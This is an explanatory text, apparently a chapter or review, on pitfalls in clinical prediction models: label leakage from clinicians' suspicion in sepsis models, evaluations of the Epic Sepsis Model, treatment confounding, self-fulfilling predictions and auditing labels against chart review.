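### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the data

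The Sepsis-3 label depends on clinicians' suspicion, because a patient who never has a culture or receives antibiotics cannot count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only sepsis that clinicians eventually treated. Heart attack labels are selective in the same way, but the Sepsis-3 definition itself includes the test and the treatment.

Clinicians' suspicion also affects the model's inputs. A worried doctor orders a lactate (a blood test for poor circulation) and asks the nurse to check on the patient every hour. An unscheduled blood test at 3 a.m. suggests that somebody is concerned, whatever the result. A model can learn that such orders often precede a sepsis label and raise its score as soon as a doctor places one, so the alert goes to the same doctor who placed the order.

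Orders and other care activity can predict outcomes well without any measurements of the patient's body. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations that built models from administrative data and records of what the care team did. The models had no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, but came close to the published performance of models that used the whole health record. This shows that a high AUROC is weak evidence that a model has detected something in the patient that clinicians have missed. Because the comparison was with published benchmarks, it doesn't show that laboratory results add nothing.

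This differs from ordinary data leakage, in which developers train or test a model on information that would not exist at the prediction time, such as final billing codes or unreported laboratory results. Developers can find such errors by reconstructing the record as it stood at that time. A lactate order placed at 11:00 and used in a prediction at 11:15 passes that check because it was already in the record.

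Kamran and colleagues use "label leakage" for both the sepsis problem and its effect on measured accuracy. Yang and colleagues prefer to distinguish the two problems, because freezing the record solves only one of them. Removing orders from the inputs doesn't fully solve the other, since clinicians' suspicion of sepsis also affects how often nurses measure blood pressure.

Suppose that at hour 1 a doctor correctly suspects disease in every patient who has it and in nobody else, and orders a test for each of them. At hour 2 the model uses those orders to raise an alert for the same patients, and the record confirms their disease some hours later. The AUROC is 1, every alert comes before the recorded event, and the record contains no leakage, but every alert comes an hour after the doctor suspected the disease.

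More generally, let *W* be the disease, *B* the doctor's existing assessment, *A* the orders in the record and *V* the model's other inputs. If the orders carry no information about the disease beyond what is already in *B* and *V*, then the model's output *S* satisfies

*I*(*W*; *S* | *V*, *B*) = 0,

where *I* is the information that *S* provides about *W* to someone who already knows *V* and *B*. Such a score may still help a busy doctor who hasn't taken in everything in *V*, or a colleague who doesn't know of the first doctor's concern. The condition can also fail. If a hospital's protocol orders a lactate for everyone with a certain blood pressure, the order doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion.

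A model that depends on clinicians' suspicion is also only as reliable as the clinicians. In a constructed example from Yang and colleagues, two groups of clinicians see the same mix of patients, half of whom have the condition. One group's suspicion is right 90% of the time and the other's 60%. A model trained on both groups, with their orders as its only input, predicts a 75% risk for patients with an order and 25% for those without. It classifies 90% of patients correctly in the first group and 60% in the second. In the second group, its mean squared error (0.2625) is slightly worse than that of predicting 50% for everyone (0.25). So the model would help least in hospitals whose staff most often miss the condition.

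### The Epic Sepsis Model, early and updated

In 2018, Epic Systems released a sepsis model to go with the health record software it sells to many American hospitals. The early version was a regression formula that scored every patient from 0 to 100 and included antibiotics among its inputs. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. An external validation across 38,455 hospitalisations, using a definition of sepsis based on SEP-1, found 0.63. Dutta and colleagues mention another study that found 0.83 with a label based on diagnosis codes, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

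Kamran and colleagues then asked how much of the early model's accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and counted patients as having sepsis if they met either the CDC definition or the study's version of SEP-1. They used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a proxy for when clinicians recognised sepsis. They scored each hospitalisation by the model's highest output before a cut-off time, and varied that time.

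| Predictions included | AUROC | Flagged stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of a treatment plan | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

With the last cut-off, the model did no better than chance. The result depended on which order marked recognition, with an AUROC of 0.61 before the first order for fluids but 0.53 before the first blood culture.

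Some of the fall may come from the scoring method. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while half of those without it stayed for more than 86 hours and so had much longer to reach a high score by chance. An earlier cut-off leaves the patients with sepsis even less time, which may be why the AUROC dropped slightly below 0.5. It also gives the model less data about them, as Kamran and colleagues recognise. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is still good evidence that the early model gave little warning before treatment, but it doesn't measure how much the model's performance depended on doctors' suspicion.

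Epic released an updated version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from decision trees that each hospital can train further on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to the company, while more than 100 organisations still had the earlier version. Wong and colleagues tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with Sepsis-3 as the label, and the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they moved the cut-off time from Sepsis-3 onset to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate or a culture, if that came earlier, the range was 0.80 to 0.90.

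This fall is much smaller than the early version's, which suggests that the updated model identifies many patients before clinicians place an order. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before recognition, depending on the health system. False alarms remain a serious problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters had sepsis.

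But the difference between 0.47 and 0.80 to 0.90 is not all evidence of a better model, because the studies used different definitions of sepsis, different timing rules and different patients. Kamran and colleagues included only people admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues also included emergency visitors, most of whom are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. The choice of patients can change the AUROC a great deal. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the updated model's AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

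Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores in that situation. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis encounters, depending on the health system.

A model's measured performance also depends on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge a patient's whole stay by a single score, such as the highest, even though the model produces a new score every few minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score correctly predicted sepsis within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts for each correct one.

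The fairest comparison comes from the same study, which also ran the early version in the background. The early version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the update. The update was therefore better, but by much less than the figures from separate studies suggest. Even this comparison slightly favours the update, because clinicians could see its alerts and may have ordered cultures and antibiotics in response, which would have created some of the labels it was predicting. This effect was probably small, since the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch.

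Dutta and colleagues, whose clinicians never saw the scores, also tried cutting off predictions at recognition. Ending them at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3, because they already dated Sepsis-3 to the first culture or antibiotic and the new cut-off removed almost nothing. Ending them at the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance did not fall significantly before recognition. Precision rose at the same time, a sign that the cut-off had also changed which patients were compared. Yang and colleagues warn of this problem and advise against interpreting the difference between two cut-offs as the contribution of clinical judgment.

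### Testing whether a model comes first

The evidence Yang and colleagues ask developers for depends on what the developers claim. To claim that a model predicts a future outcome before clinicians recognise the problem, developers should choose a proxy for recognition in advance, test only predictions made before it, and then repeat the test with other reasonable proxies. A claim that the model detects a change already under way needs more evidence.

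| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Reviewers who see only the record up to this time find her recovery normal |
| 08:00 | Reviewers who see the record up to this time find that she has departed from a normal recovery |
| 09:00 | The model's score passes the threshold |
| 11:00 | A doctor orders a lactate and blood cultures, which serve as the recognition proxy |
| 15:00 | She meets the Sepsis-3 criteria |

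A developer could advertise six hours' warning, from 09:00 to 15:00. Yang and colleagues split this into two parts:

event − alert = (recognition − alert) + (event − recognition).

Here, the score passed the threshold two hours before the doctor acted, and the other four hours passed afterwards. If the score had passed the threshold at 11:30, half an hour after the doctor ordered the lactate test, the developer could still claim three and a half hours' warning.

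The framework has three tests. In the first, independent reviewers establish when the change became recognisable, using only the information available at each time and without seeing the model's output. The records they review include patients who never developed sepsis. For this patient, the change became recognisable after 06:00 and no later than 08:00. Developers can use a rule they have validated for this purpose instead of reviewers.

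The second test compares the model's scores with those judgments across all patients, measuring its calibration and the number of false alerts. A model that raised an alert for everyone at 09:00 would fail this test, even though it would have done well with this patient.

The third test concerns timing. An alert at 05:00 would count as a forecast because there was nothing yet to recognise. An alert at 07:00 would be impossible to classify. The alert at 09:00 counts as early recognition because it came after the change was recognisable but before the doctor's order. However, if a nurse had written "looks septic, doctor informed" at 08:30 and that note were used as the proxy, the alert would have been half an hour late. Yang and colleagues therefore want the analysis repeated with different proxies, though no proxy can show when a clinician first felt uneasy.

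The proposal has not been tried on a real model, and it would take a lot of work because reviewers must judge each patient at several points in time. The evidence they review may also include measurements that a nurse took only because she was worried. The timing test covers only patients whose problem clinicians eventually recognised. Patients whose problem nobody recognised have no proxy time, so they count only in the second test, although an early warning could help them most.

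### Death, cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care

Many hospitals also use models to detect deterioration from any cause and alert a rapid response team. The usual labels are death, cardiac arrest, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or any of these within a period such as 24 hours. Models trained on different labels can rank the same patients differently.

| Patient | Death | Cardiac arrest with attempted resuscitation | Transfer to intensive care | Any of the three |
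|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying of cancer, has declined resuscitation and intensive care | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Has worsening pneumonia, otherwise healthy | 2% | 1% | 35% | 36% |
| Has heart failure and an unstable heart rhythm | 4% | 6% | 12% | 17% |

A team that can visit only one patient would go to the first using a model trained on death, the second using a model trained on transfer, and the third using a model trained on cardiac arrest. All the predicted risks may be accurate. The patient with cancer may need a visit from the palliative care team, but she has already refused most of what a rapid response team could offer.

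Evidence from other fields suggests that the choice of label can greatly change which patients a model ranks highest. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the top 5% of cases ranked by different models. Two mammogram models that both predicted cancer shared 46.6% of their top cases. The newer one shared only 2.5% with a model from the same team that predicted breast density, less than the 5% expected by chance. Two heart-tracing models that predicted cardiac events within 90 days shared 49.6%, but one of them shared only 14.2% with a model that predicted long-term cardiovascular death. That last pair also had different training data, so the label may not explain the whole difference. None of these models predicts deterioration on a ward, where death and transfer are probably more closely related than cancer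 and breast density.

A transfer to intensive care is a decision as well as a sign of illness. Leaving aside transfers for other reasons,

P(transfer) = P(ill enough) × P(bed free and team accepts | ill enough).

Suppose 20 ward patients become ill enough for intensive care each week, and the unit has 15 free beds in a quiet week and 5 in a busy one. If every free bed is filled, a label based on transfer to intensive care is positive for 75% of these patients in the quiet week and 25% in the busy week, even though they are equally ill. If the unit is usually full in winter, a model that has the date among its inputs can learn to predict a lower risk for pneumonia in January. Transfer also depends on what each hospital's wards can treat. Some wards can give high-flow oxygen themselves, while others have to transfer every patient who needs it. A model trained in one kind of hospital will be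 badly calibrated in the other, even if the patients are the same.

Combining the three outcomes gives developers more events to learn from, and picks up patients who die on the ward because no bed was free. It misses those who had a terrible night there and survived, some of them because early treatment prevented the event. The most common outcome also dominates the result. The AUROC of a combined label is the average of the AUROCs for each outcome, weighted by its share of the events, as long as the comparison patients are the same. If 80% of events are transfers, which a model ranks with an AUROC of 0.9, and it ranks the rest no better than chance, the combined figure is

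0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

A model's overall result on a combined label can look respectable even if the model cannot predict death or cardiac arrest at all. Developers who use a combined label should therefore publish the results for each outcome in it.

They can also replace the transfer with the request for an intensive care assessment, which comes earlier and doesn't need a free bed. Yang and colleagues list such assessments among their recognition proxies, so a model trained on them would predict when a clinician becomes worried. Bed supply may still influence the label somewhat, because doctors who know the unit is full may not request an assessment.

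## When treatment changes the outcome being predicted

Treatment also affects who dies, although death seems a more objective label than transfer to intensive care. A project in the mid-1990s aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

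The team also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

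The neural networks had almost certainly learned that asthma lowered risk, and the team could have corrected that. But nobody could inspect the networks for similar patterns, so the team chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could change that weight by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. The researchers suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither change would show how much higher the risk would be at home. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for an American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting,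 the doctors had a second explanation, which was that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. If so, they might keep part of their advantage wherever doctors treated them.

### Risk under usual care and under a stated treatment

In an invented example, a hospital sees 100 pneumonia patients with asthma and 100 without. Under usual care, doctors admit everyone with asthma and a random half of the others.

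| | Risk of death if sent home | Risk under usual care | Risk if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 8% | 6% |

A model trained on past deaths would predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 8% for the others, and both figures would be correct for usual care. If the hospital had only 100 beds and sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it would send home everyone with asthma. Twenty of them would die, along with six of the admitted patients, for a total of 26 deaths. If it sent home the patients without asthma instead, there would be 15 deaths, ten at home and five among the patients with asthma in hospital.

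Let *X* be a patient's recorded features and let *Y* be 1 if the patient dies. *Y*(0) is the outcome if the hospital sends the patient home and *Y*(1) the outcome if it admits them. The three quantities are

risk under usual care = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*)

risk if sent home = P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*)

difference between treatments = P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*) − P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*).

For the home visits discussed earlier, *Y*(0) meant the outcome under usual care, because the visits were added to it. Admission is already part of usual care, so here the first two quantities differ. Under usual care, half of the patients without asthma receive each of the two treatments, so their risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 6% = 8%.

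Risk under usual care is the right quantity to predict when treatment will stay the same, as when an insurer forecasts how many patients will die. Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A doctor judging whether a patient can safely go home needs to know the risk if the patient is sent home. Choosing between treatments, or deciding who gets the last bed, requires the difference in risk between the options, which is 15 percentage points for patients with asthma and 4 for the others.

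### Must a prediction answer a "what if" question?

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this problem target specification bias. It arises when the label doesn't match the target as decision makers define it. In the pneumonia project, doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, but the records showed who died after receiving different care. This mismatch existed even though there is no reason to think that anyone miscounted deaths.

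More data from the same hospital would not reveal the bias, because doctors there would keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care. Tal distinguishes this bias from the one caused by using cost to measure illness, which developers can reduce by choosing a better label. Even a perfect record of deaths shows only what happened to patients under the care they received.

Tal borrows his remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second by the radiation of an undisturbed caesium atom, a condition no laboratory can fully achieve, so they treat every real clock as slightly inaccurate. For example, they vary the density of the atoms, estimate how the clock would run at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's accuracy. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy similarly, by comparing its predictions with the outcome that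 would occur under stated conditions and giving a margin of uncertainty. He acknowledges that methods for doing so are at an early stage. Hospitals also can't vary conditions as freely as physicists can. They can't, for instance, withhold intensive care from people with asthma to measure their risk of death without it.

Tal argues that a model can match its label and still be inaccurate about what decision makers want to know. One objection is that machine learning was never designed to answer "what if" questions, and that a model is accurate if the associations it has learned match those in the world, as the pneumonia models' associations did. Tal replies that this confuses the label with the target.

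The reply holds for models offered as a way to decide whom to admit, because that use assumes an answer to a "what if" question. It doesn't show that every use of a model requires such an answer. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, point out that ordinary prediction models estimate the probability of an outcome from characteristics that may or may not cause it. They consider it overstated and misleading to call any non-causal model potentially futile or harmful. That is a fair defence of models used for forecasting, but it doesn't cover the planned use of the pneumonia models.

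Tal describes the target as death if all patients receive the same quality of care, which is also incomplete because it doesn't specify the treatment. In the invented hospital, patients with asthma have a higher risk than other patients if everyone goes home, but a lower risk if everyone is admitted. Developers therefore have to specify which treatment all patients are assumed to receive, and Tal recognises that doctors may need a separate prediction for each one.

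### Common shortcuts

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes a review of 16 models that predict death among people on dialysis, some of whom later receive a kidney transplant. Three models counted deaths after a transplant, and three left out everyone who received one. Five ended follow-up at the transplant, without an explanation of how this changed the meaning of the predicted risk. The reports on the other five did not mention how transplants were handled.

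Van Geloven and colleagues compared such choices using records of 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, 749 of whom received a transplant. The table gives their ten-year estimates for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

| Outcome within ten years | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Death, if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
| Death, with transplants as available as in the data | 43% |
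| Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |

The model predicted risk from only age and type of dialysis, and the researchers did not intend it for real patients. But if a website showed any of these figures simply as "your risk", patients would not know which risk the figure estimated.

The simplest shortcut is to ignore treatment that starts after the prediction. QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, was developed in people who weren't taking statins at the start, and its developers ignored any statins those people took later. The score therefore estimates risk in a population where some people will start statins. A doctor who reads it as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may not prescribe them to someone who needs them. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) call the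 underlying problem "treatment drop-in" in their commentary of that name.

Developers sometimes train only on untreated patients instead. Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded features, but half are frail and the database doesn't record frailty.

| | 100 frail patients | 100 sturdy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 80, of whom 16 die (20%) | 20, of whom 1 dies (5%) |
| Sent home | 20, of whom 6 die (30%) | 80, of whom 4 die (5%) |

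If the hospital sent everyone home, 30 frail and 5 sturdy patients would die, a risk of 17.5%. A model trained only on patients the hospital actually sent home would predict 10%, because most of them were sturdy. In the asthma example, this approach would fail completely, since no patients with asthma went home.

Adding treatment as an input lets developers ask for a prediction without treatment, but that prediction can be misleading if the model lacks information that influenced who was treated. A model without information on frailty would learn that 17% of admitted patients die, compared with only 10% of those sent home. Admission would appear to increase the risk of death, although it saves one in ten frail patients and makes no difference to sturdy ones. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) warns that such comparisons require causal inference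 for this reason. Later treatment may also be unknown when the prediction is made. For example, nobody knows on the first day of dialysis whether the patient will receive a transplant two years later.

Some developers count the treatment itself as an outcome. This can make sense if the treatment almost certainly prevented an imminent event, as when doctors open a blocked artery just before a heart attack. But a label that combines death and kidney transplant counts them as the same outcome. In the Dutch data, 50-year-olds and 70-year-olds had very similar combined risks, because the younger patients were less likely to die and more likely to receive a transplant. Caruana and colleagues mention repairing the neural networks by recording every patient with asthma as having died, but note that this confuses care with death.

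### Estimating the risk without treatment

Randomised trials are the most direct way to estimate risk under a stated treatment. A model fitted to patients randomly assigned to no treatment estimates the untreated risk for similar people, and one fitted to both arms can estimate how much treatment changes that risk. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) explains how to do this for yes-or-no outcomes. But these models need large trials with detailed information on each patient.

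Developers can also combine ordinary records with a treatment effect measured in trials, an approach that Sperrin and colleagues consider pragmatic and promising. If trials show that a drug reduces risk by a quarter, a group with a 9% risk on the drug would have a 12% risk without it. This calculation assumes that the drug works as well for the patients in the records as it did for those in the trials.

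Without trial data, developers can reweight patients. In the frailty example, the hospital sent home 20% of frail patients and 80% of sturdy ones. If the database did record frailty, developers could weight each frail patient sent home by 1/0.2 = 5 and each sturdy one by 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted number of deaths is then

6 × 5 + 4 × 1.25 = 35,

which out of 200 patients gives the correct risk of 17.5%. Another method, the g-formula, predicts the risk at home for each type of patient and averages the results: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. For a treatment that can start at any time, developers have to update the weights as patients' health changes, because doctors base their decisions on those changes.

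Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions behind these estimates. Exchangeability, the hardest to satisfy, requires developers to have measured and corrected for whatever influenced both treatment and outcome. If the database doesn't record frailty, both methods give 10%, and developers can't tell from the data that the figure is wrong. They have to ask the clinicians who made the treatment decisions what they took into account.

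Positivity requires that patients with every combination of features had some chance of each treatment. Developers can partly check this, and the asthma example fails the check because the hospital admitted everyone with asthma. Any estimate of their risk at home would have to come from another hospital, a trial or expert judgment. The third assumption, consistency, is that a patient who went untreated would have had the same outcome had the treatment been unavailable. It would fail if people behaved differently knowing that no treatment was available, but van Geloven and colleagues think this is rarely a serious problem.

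The 59–62% estimate for dialysis patients comes from four versions of the analysis. Two assumed that only age and type of dialysis influenced who received a transplant, and two also used repeated measurements of other diseases, body mass index and blood calcium. The close agreement suggests that adding those measurements matters little, but it is weak evidence about influences that weren't measured. If surgeons chose patients who were fitter in ways the data didn't record, the true risk without transplants would be lower than all four estimates.

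### Correcting the label at the same time

The methods above assume that the label is correct. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) propose a way to correct for label errors and the effects of treatment together. They argue that treatment can change both the outcome and how often the label is wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues use the example of the care-management programme in which cost served as a proxy for need. Among patients without the need, cost wrongly indicated it for 37% overall and 64% of those enrolled. Among patients with the need, cost missed it for 38% overall and 13% of those enrolled. They suggest that closer supervision raised enrolled patients' costs, even after accounting for their need. Selection may also explain part of the difference, since the programme enrolled people partly because the algorithm predicted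 high costs for them.

For a given treatment, let *α* be the share of patients without the target outcome whom the label wrongly marks as having it, and *β* the share with the outcome whom the label misses. Then

recorded risk = (1 − *β*) × true risk + *α* × (1 − true risk),

which rearranges to

true risk = (recorded risk − *α*)/(1 − *α* − *β*).

Developers need outside knowledge to find the two error rates. Suppose they know of one group that cannot have the disease and another that certainly has it, and the label is positive for 4% of the first and 74% of the second. Then *α* is 4% and *β* is 26%, and a recorded risk of 25% corresponds to a true risk of (0.25 − 0.04)/(0.74 − 0.04), or 30%. A reliable estimate of how common the disease is can replace either group. The full method builds this correction into training and reweights patients to account for who received the treatment.

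Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases with five combinations of label error rates. A model trained on the true untreated outcomes had an accuracy of 77%. Their method's accuracy was 73% to 75% when they supplied the correct error rates, but 65% to 69% when the error rates were estimated. A model with perfect labels that ignored treatment had an accuracy of about 61%. A model that allowed for treatment but not label errors ranged from 51% to 75%, and for two of the five combinations it was more accurate than the full method with estimated error rates.

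Correcting for both problems is therefore most useful when developers already have good information about the label's errors. The method also assumes that error rates are the same for all patients who receive the same treatment. The codes for recurrent colorectal cancer, which seemed to be wrong more often for Hispanic patients, would violate that assumption. Guerdan and colleagues say developers can combine this method with ones that allow error rates to vary between patients.

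### Predictions that bring about the outcome

Using a model can change treatment, and with it the outcomes that the model predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows and treats only the patients it expects to live longest. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they don't get the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

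In this invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. Without it, only 20 of the second group survive that long.

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

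Twenty people who would otherwise have survived to six months died earlier because of the model, yet its AUROC rose. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would consider the model a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this must happen under certain conditions. One yes-or-no feature divides the patients, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat everyone but now treats only those with a good predicted outcome. If *Y* = 1 means survival and the treatment helps both groups, so that

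P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*) > P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*),

then the group that loses the treatment does worse and the AUROC cannot fall. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on past data, so better validation before release would not prevent the harm.

The meaning of a change in AUROC depends on how the hospital treated patients before and whom it treats now. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simple setting, only one group's treatment changes, so we can work out whether the change was harmful.

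| Before | With the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

Hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one before introducing a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to evaluate new models with a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model, and they don't recommend using the table for this.

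A calibration check would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But good calibration after release isn't a sign of benefit either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after use only if treatment stays the same or changes just for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect, so a model that improves outcomes by changing treatment must lose its calibration.

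Self-fulfilling predictions can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO (the use of a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body) from patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure below that threshold, they will stop receiving ECMO. ECMO may later improve enough to save many of them, but the hospital won't be able to learn this from its own data because it no longer gives them the treatment.

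A prediction can be self-fulfilling even when it changes only how the outcome comes about, not the outcome itself (*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, 2024). If doctors withdraw treatment because they predict that a patient will die, the death follows from their decision even if the patient would have died anyway, and they can't learn from it whether the prediction was right.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. But doctors may have treated these patients because they looked healthier than the model predicted, which brings back the problem of exchangeability.

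### Warnings that prevent the outcome

Successful warnings can make a model look less accurate, because they prevent the events it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra help. Another 45 patients deteriorate among the 900 it doesn't flag. A response team visits every flagged patient and prevents 30 of the 40 events. The share of flagged patients who deteriorate falls from 40% to 10%, and the flag's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.54.

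AUROC can also fall because a model predicts poorly in a new hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a benefit to patients might help explain results such as the disappointing external validation of Epic's early sepsis model. This is possible, but they offer no evidence that the alerts prevented sepsis there, and the Michigan study of the same model makes poor prediction a more likely explanation.

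Retraining can undo this success. If the hospital in the example retrains its model on the new records, the model will predict a 10% risk for patients like those it flagged before. That is below the 20% alert threshold, so the model will stop flagging them, the team will stop visiting, and their risk will return to 40%. The next round of retraining would restore the alerts. This is the same as the asthma problem, except that here the model's alerts prompted the treatment that lowered the risk.

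To avoid this, the hospital should record which patients it flagged and visited, and estimate the risk they would have faced without a visit. But if the team visited every high-risk patient, positivity fails and the new records can't be used to estimate that risk. The hospital could estimate it from patients whom the team missed because it was busy, as long as busy days don't make patients more likely to deteriorate for other reasons. Otherwise, the hospital would have to rely on data from before the model's release or randomly withhold some visits, which would be hard to justify once it had good evidence that visits save lives.

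## Checking a label against better evidence

A label audit compares a label with better evidence about the target, usually for a few hundred patients. Developers can do one before they train a model, and a hospital can do one on a product it has bought if it knows what the label was. The steps are:

1. Write down the target in words that a clinician could apply to a single patient.
2. List the candidate labels, including any that would require new data.
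3. Trace how each value gets into the record.
4. Have clinicians read a sample of charts, including those of patients with negative labels.
5. Compare the label with measures that neither the label nor the model uses.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each group of patients whose labels might be wrong more often.
7. Retrain the model on the most plausible alternative labels and change nothing else.
8. See which patients cross the threshold under one label but not another, and read their charts.

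Suppose a hospital has 10,000 older patients and wants a specialist nurse to see those with heart failure, meaning the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. The target is whether a patient has heart failure now, diagnosed or not. In the table, BNP is a blood test whose result usually rises when the heart is under strain.

| Candidate label | How a patient gets a 1 | Who has heart failure but gets a 0 |
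|---|---|---|
| Billing code | A doctor records the diagnosis and someone codes it | People diagnosed elsewhere, or seen here only for other problems |
| Raised BNP and a prescription for a diuretic | A doctor suspects fluid build-up, tests for it and treats it | People nobody tested, and some whose BNP stays low |
| Ultrasound report of a weak heart | A doctor refers the patient for a scan | People nobody scanned, and those whose heart pumps normally but fills poorly |
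| Admission for heart failure | The disease gets bad enough for a hospital stay | People who manage at home |

In *Bias in medical AI*, Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024) note that poorer patients are more likely to get care from several institutions, so a label built from one hospital's billing codes is more likely to miss their diagnoses.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) recommends that publishers of health datasets record who chose the labels and how the labels were produced. It also recommends that they identify labels at high risk of bias, such as proxies and labels that depend on someone's discretion.

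### Which charts to read

Reading only the charts of patients with the code shows how many of the codes are right, but not how many cases the code missed. The sample therefore also has to include patients without the code, usually in larger numbers because few of them are cases.

In the invented hospital, 600 patients have the code. Reviewers read 200 of their charts, chosen at random, and confirm heart failure in 170 (85%). They also read 400 charts from the 9,400 patients without the code and find heart failure in 22 (5.5%). Applied to all 10,000 patients, these rates give 510 true cases with the code and 517 without it. The code's sensitivity, the share of true cases that carry it, is about 50%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease who don't carry it, is about 99%.

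The scaling matters because the team read a third of the coded charts but only about 4% of the others. Without scaling, the team would divide the 170 coded cases by the 192 cases it found and report a sensitivity of 89%.

The estimate of missed cases depends on 22 charts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7% to 8.2% of uncoded patients, so the sensitivity could be between about 40% and 60%. Sampling likely and unlikely cases separately would make the estimate more precise. Suppose 1,400 of the uncoded patients have a raised BNP or a diuretic prescription, and 30% of them have heart failure, compared with 1.2% of the other 8,000. If the team reads 200 charts from each group, the margin of error on the number of missed cases falls from about 210 to about 150.

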